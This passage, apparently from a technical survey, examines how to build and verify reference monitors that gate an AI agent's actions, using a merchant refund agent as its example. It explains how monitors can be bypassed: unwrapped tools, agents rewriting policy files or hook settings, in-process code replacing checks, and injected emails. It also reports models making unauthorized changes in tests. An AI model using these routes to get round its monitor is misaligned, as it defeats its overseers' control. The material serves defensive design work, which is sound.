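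The service must make the check and the change in one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction, or the gap reopens between them. This is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The approval service then issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and expires, and the other service uses it up in the same transaction as the change. If the employee withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires, at most τ + 2ε later, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either clock.

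The merchant's refund service can't include the payment company's transfer in its database transaction. It could check the approval and mark the invoice as refunded in one transaction, and then send the payment instruction. Withdrawing the approval between those two steps would be too late to stop the transfer.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, selects a complete justification for the service to check. In tests with LangChain, five models requested changes, and a script altered the approval or the underlying record before the changes ran. LangChain's normal path applied all 28 unauthorized changes across 23 runs, and the version with CommitGate refused all 28. The models had no turn between the alteration and the change, so a more careful model could not have prevented the unauthorized changes.

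When a model does get a turn, telling it that the authority has changed helps. In another set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change to complete 25 of 36 tasks when it wasn't told, but only one of 36 when it was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 tasks without notice and in none with it. Santos-Grueiro scripted these changes in authority too, so the results don't show how often approvals lapse in practice.

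The complete path, including a reservation passed between two services, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate accounted for little of that time, as its admission check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than the check in a simpler program enforcing the same policy.

A policy that ties approvals to too many facts cancels them unnecessarily. When an approval depended on the whole record, a change to an unrelated field canceled it. In a test where sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen reservations out of date. The merchant would do better to tie a refund's approval to the invoice's unpaid balance than to the entire customer file, where a colleague's note could block the refund.

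### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Sometimes the monitor can't yet tell whether an action is harmful. *Kairos* gives the example of a coding agent that follows an online guide and adds a script that runs whenever it commits code. Many honest guides recommend this. The attack becomes clear only when the script runs and tries to send out a private key.

Kairos therefore holds doubtful actions and decides just before they become irreversible. It puts a file change in a copy that only the agent can use. A request that changes something elsewhere waits at the boundary, and the agent continues with a stand-in reply. Kairos decides on a request for information immediately because the agent needs the real answer. After a person or a second model reviews the held actions, Kairos carries them out or discards them.

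While a refund is held, the merchant's agent might carry on as if the payment had succeeded. Kairos would have to decide on the refund before the agent could email the customer to confirm it. If Kairos refused the refund, it would have to tell the agent, because it can't remove the stand-in reply from what the model has already read.

This confusion lowered the agent's success rate. On open-ended tasks under attack, the agent kept 90% of its usual success rate when it had to continue past one held action, but only 62% when there were two or more. The reviewing model also raised token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

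Kairos decides just before the action runs, so facts have little time to change. But its rules cover where values came from and where data may go, so the merchant would need the refund service to check whether an employee's earlier approval was still valid.

### Getting every action to the gate

SoundGate's guarantees hold only if every action goes to the gate first, a condition Khan states openly. Complete mediation therefore depends on how actions are routed. The wrapper that routes them is only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to put it around each tool, so it is another opt-in check. A tool without the wrapper bypasses the gate. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it misses calls determined at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

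Khan's stronger remedy is a kernel rule that lets a tool's process connect only to the gate. If a developer forgets the wrapper, the tool's first connection fails with a noticeable error. Khan tested it with all five Python frameworks. The rule covers only network traffic, so file changes need further sandbox rules. A refund tool couldn't reach the payment company, so the merchant would need a separate program to send the refunds that the gate releases.

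CommitGate depends on the same condition, since Santos-Grueiro excludes any change that doesn't go through the protected service. Kairos meets that condition by placing the whole agent in a virtual machine, as long as the machine has no other way out.

Even with perfect routing, the order server remains a problem. The gate can hold the agent's request to cancel an order until an employee approves it. But once the gate releases the request, the order server pays the refund itself, and the account on the order may have changed since the approval.

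## Whether the monitor can be protected and verified

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the check that limits it. The merchant's shell, for example, might open the refund policy file and raise the limit from $200 to $5,000. Every refund would still go through the check, but the check would now approve one for $4,500. Anderson required a monitor to be tamper-proof for this reason, and also small enough to verify.

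### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Wherever the check runs, the merchant has to protect the check's code and policy, the credentials that make an action possible, and any approval records. An agent that can write its own approval can pass the check without tampering with it, and one that holds the payment key may be able to make payments without going through the check.

Most access-control systems for agents make their decisions inside the agent's own process, according to Toyoda and colleagues. This is reasonable if the process runs only code the developer wrote. But if a tool runs Python written by the model in that process, the code can replace the check with a function that approves everything, or add an account to the verified set in memory. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization system that relies on the identity of Python objects to stop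 an agent from changing policy or issuing approvals, but warns that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

A hook has a similar weakness if the agent can write to the file that registers it. A coding agent could delete the hook from its settings, and the framework would stop calling the hook after reloading the file. Codex avoids this by keeping its configuration read-only. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes from its guarantee any policy that allows changes to the policy itself or to the state of the monitor's process. An ordinary rule such as "the agent may write anywhere in the home directory" could therefore void the guarantee.

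Running the monitor in a separate process gives it its own memory but doesn't necessarily protect its files. If the monitor and the shell run under the same user account, a shell command can usually stop the monitor or rewrite its policy. The monitor needs its own account or, better, its own machine. The code that enforces the monitor's decisions also needs protection. Agenra makes decisions in a separate process, but Python code in the application runs the tools, so an attacker who changed that code could ignore the decisions.

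A hostile shell cannot bypass a check in the kernel unless the agent has administrator rights or exploits a kernel flaw. Kairos puts the monitor outside the agent's virtual machine. In its prototype, the agent's credentials stay inside the machine, where an injected command could read them, but the monitor still checks any request that uses them. *Kairos* cites recent incidents in which agents compromised infrastructure far outside their tasks.

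The table lists what the agent must be unable to change or, in the case of credentials, read.

| Placement | Code | Policy | Credentials | Approval records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as agent-run code | The framework's memory and source files | Rules in memory and the file they come from | Keys in memory or the environment | Approvals in memory |
| Hook | The script and the settings that register it | Any file the script reads | Keys that another tool could use | Any file the script trusts |
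| Separate process | The monitor and the code that obeys it | The monitor's own files | Keys, which the monitor can attach to approved requests | The monitor's database |
| Kernel | The kernel and the program that loads the rules | Rule files and administrator rights | Keys, which a proxy outside the sandbox can attach | The records of the program that handles approvals |

### Where the policy may come from

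Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy covers rules drafted offline, loaded at the start of a session or refreshed later. Without the ban, a hostile email that changed the account in a refund request could also change the list that ScopeGate checks the account against.

Kairos applies a similar rule to facts. It records the values the agent has received from trusted sources, and the agent's own output cannot add to that record. When the agent writes to a file, the file takes on the least trusted label of anything the agent has read. If an email led the merchant's agent to add a thief's account to the list of verified accounts, Kairos would stop treating the list as trusted.

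A total ban is hard to follow when models help write configuration. A merchant who asked a coding agent to draft the refund rules would break the ban, even if staff reviewed every line. Some systems also have too many rules to write by hand, as with the project instructions that a model translated for ActPlane. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists "Who writes an agent's capability boundary?" among its open problems.

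One safer way to use a model's help is ActPlane's rule that an agent may only add restrictions. Another is to let untrusted software propose a change and have a small, trusted program check it. When a developer revises a policy in Agenra, ordinary Python code proposes an argument that existing workflows will still run, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the argument. A merchant could treat a model's draft the same way, but a person would still have to decide which property to check.

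The ban costs little for the list of verified accounts, because the merchant's own records supply it.

### What it means to verify a monitor

People who call a monitor "verified" may mean any of three claims:

- The decision is correct. The monitor allows a call exactly when its policy permits the call.
- The monitor always gets to decide. No action takes effect without a decision.
- The policy matches what its author meant.

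The first claim was false for ScopeGate because of its NaN bug. The second is false if a shell command can contact the payment company, and the third is false if the refund policy omits the list of verified accounts. Most proofs concern the first claim, as Khan's did for SoundGate. The CQUAL analysis of Linux hooks addressed part of the second.

### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

Agenra checks tool calls with a core written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. In its main example, an agent must email the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. When the agent proposes the email, the call goes through these steps:

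1. Python code passes the request to the Lean core, which retrieves the stored text and address.
2. The core checks that the text is public, that it came from the tool that extracts public fields, and that the address matches the result of a particular directory lookup.
3. The core checks that the user's permissions and the application's separate limits both allow another email.
4. It deducts the email from both limits, and only then does the Python code run the email tool. A failed attempt still counts.

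Many of the proofs cover the functions that actually run, including the one that uses up an approval before the tool starts. They assume the system handles one call at a time.

Shivakumar and colleagues state that they still trust the application to describe its tools accurately and label its data sources correctly. They also trust the Python code to translate the policy faithfully and run exactly the call that the core checked, and the Lean compiler and runtime to work correctly.

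A fault in any of these can defeat a correct decision. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool without listing all its effects, the monitor allowed an unlisted deletion. A framework callback could also log the core's refusal as an error and run the tool anyway.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines a Lean decision procedure with monitoring at the operating-system level. It runs each shell command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds the command's network requests. It translates the system calls into eleven kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and commits the changes only if the policy allows the actions. The proofs show, for example, that a developer can't cancel a denial by adding a more permissive rule.

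The proofs cover only what happens after system calls are translated. If Tether failed to recognize one way of copying a file, it could treat a copy of a secret as public and let the agent upload it. Sistla and colleagues look for such errors by fuzzing, or testing with large numbers of generated cases. They generate a sequence of file operations, carry out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compare the monitor's decision with the known correct one. Fuzzing can't show that no errors remain.

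On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and attacks through parts of the system that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases, although Tether can block all contact with a database.

### Machine-checked verdicts on agent designs

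A monitor can make correct decisions and still be part of an insecure design. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to examine 25 small agent designs. Dongol compared each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

Suppose a secret has the value σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in another, and the attacker sends the same text in both. The agent leaks the difference if the attacker observes different behaviour. Leaving out some conditions on how the runs start, the agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

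leak_agent(σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ leak_reference(σ₁, σ₂)

An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, because the reference agent discloses the calendar too. The assistant fails if an injection makes it add a password reset code to what it sends.

Ten of the designs are secure and nine leak. Whether the other six leak depends on conditions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Some of the ten were judged secure only against the attack in the example.

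Whether a control works often depends on its timing. Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The design is then secure for any plan, provided that each injection triggers a single call on a schedule fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools later leaves time for an injection to call them. Withdrawing them immediately would severely limit the merchant's agent, which has to answer customers after reading their emails.

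Approving the exact reply avoids that drawback and is secure against an attacker who can't observe timing. An injected call can use up an approval for one use of the email tool before the planned reply goes out, so that kind of approval is not secure.

The proofs are about 31,600 lines long. Anthropic's Claude Code helped generate them, and Isabelle checked every one, so readers don't have to trust Claude Code. A person still had to confirm that the definitions in Isabelle matched those in the paper.

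The theorems assume complete mediation and six other conditions on the deployment. They don't cover the merchant's main problem, for two reasons. They apply to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read untrusted text, whereas the support agent chooses each call as it goes. They also concern leaks of information, and a refund to a thief may reveal nothing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) also compares agents with a reference agent, and its examples include a support desk. Most of its insecure verdicts involve an injected call that the monitor allows but the reference agent can't make.

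### ARM's claim to all three properties

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) claims that ARM, a proxy between a model and its tool servers, meets all of Anderson's requirements for a monitor. It argues that ARM is always invoked because it is the only route to those servers, and tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process where the agent can't change the policy. It also argues that ARM is verifiable because four layers of fixed rules make each decision, and a developer can test each layer alone.

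Chinaei later qualifies the first claim, saying that complete mediation depends on sending all tool calls through the proxy, which is "not a property that code alone can guarantee". Chinaei also assumes in the threat model that the agent acts on the outside world only through tool calls. If the merchant gave this agent a shell, connections opened by an approved command would bypass ARM. The claim is fair for the deployment Chinaei describes, but it doesn't hold on the merchant's machine.

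ARM also shows that a simple monitor can make unwanted decisions. It is designed to stop an agent from leaking what it learns from a refusal. If ARM refuses to let the agent read a password file, for example, the agent may infer that the file exists and email that fact to an attacker. ARM therefore links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call, even though, as Chinaei acknowledges, the call may be harmless. The published algorithm also records the blocked call as a new refusal, so it appears to block every later call too. Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks and did not measure how often it blocks legitimate work.

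### How much code the merchant has to trust

Chinaei reports that ARM's enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, although the modules listed in the paper add up to about 1,260. By either count, the code is far smaller than the supervisor that Anderson considered too large to verify. But the trusted computing base also includes everything the monitor relies on.

| Placement and example | What must be correct | Published size |
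|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service: the merchant's refund service | The service, its machine and its control of the payment key | None |
| Framework: Agenra | The Lean core, compiler and runtime, the Python code around them, tool descriptions and data labels | None for the whole base |
| Gateway: ARM | The proxy, Python, a graph library, the operating system and the routing of calls | About 910 lines for the enforcement code |
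| Running program: SASI on x86 | The rewriting tools and one compiler | About 5,000 lines for the tools |
| Operating system: Tether | The kernel, system-call tracer, file-system layer, network proxy, translation step, and Lean | None |
| Virtual machine: Kairos | The isolation layer, the monitor and the host | None |

A general-purpose kernel isn't small enough in Anderson's sense. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, and even the part that one machine uses is far too large to analyze completely. A large agent framework fails the same test, especially if its libraries run in the same process as the check.

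The kernel's size is a weaker argument against kernel enforcement than it seems, because the other placements also rely on a kernel to keep processes apart. Moving a check from the kernel into the framework adds the framework to the trusted base without removing the kernel. The merchant gains more by moving the refund service to another machine, because an attacker who takes over the agent's kernel still doesn't control the service. Kairos removes the agent's kernel from the trusted base, but it assumes that what remains is small and gives no line count.

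AgentKernel's trusted base includes distributed services, kernel modules and language models used as classifiers. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that this base is large and asks whether simpler checks could replace one of the models. Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, so a monitor that relies on one can't meet Anderson's standard. Kairos also uses a model, but confinement doesn't depend on it. The model can release an action that the policy left undecided, but not one that the policy refused.

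### Whether the policy matches what its author meant

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended. That assumption failed during Agenra's development. The first version of the report policy required the email to contain public text, but did not require that text to come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had proposed during trials, the proved core followed this policy correctly and allowed five emails with other text. A simpler check they had written by hand refused all five.

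A new rule blocked the five emails and still allowed all six legitimate ways of completing the task. But the extraction tool could also accept an attacker's text as input, so preventing this required another rule.

Widening a permission can have unintended effects. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete file B once and a second to delete file A once, and the monitor uses the first one that fits. A developer then widens the B permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission and leaves none for B, so a task that deletes A and then B fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

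Agenra's checker looks for lost workflows of this kind. Of 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved revision isn't necessarily safe. For example, raising the limit from one email to two preserves every workflow but lets the agent send the report twice.

Tether lets a policy's author check for unsafe results more directly. The author describes a state that should never occur, such as an agent having secret data in its working memory. Tether then tries to prove that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, leads to that state. The merchant could write a similar condition for refunds above $200. Writing one for refunds made without a genuine complaint would be much harder, because the monitor has no record of which complaints are genuine.
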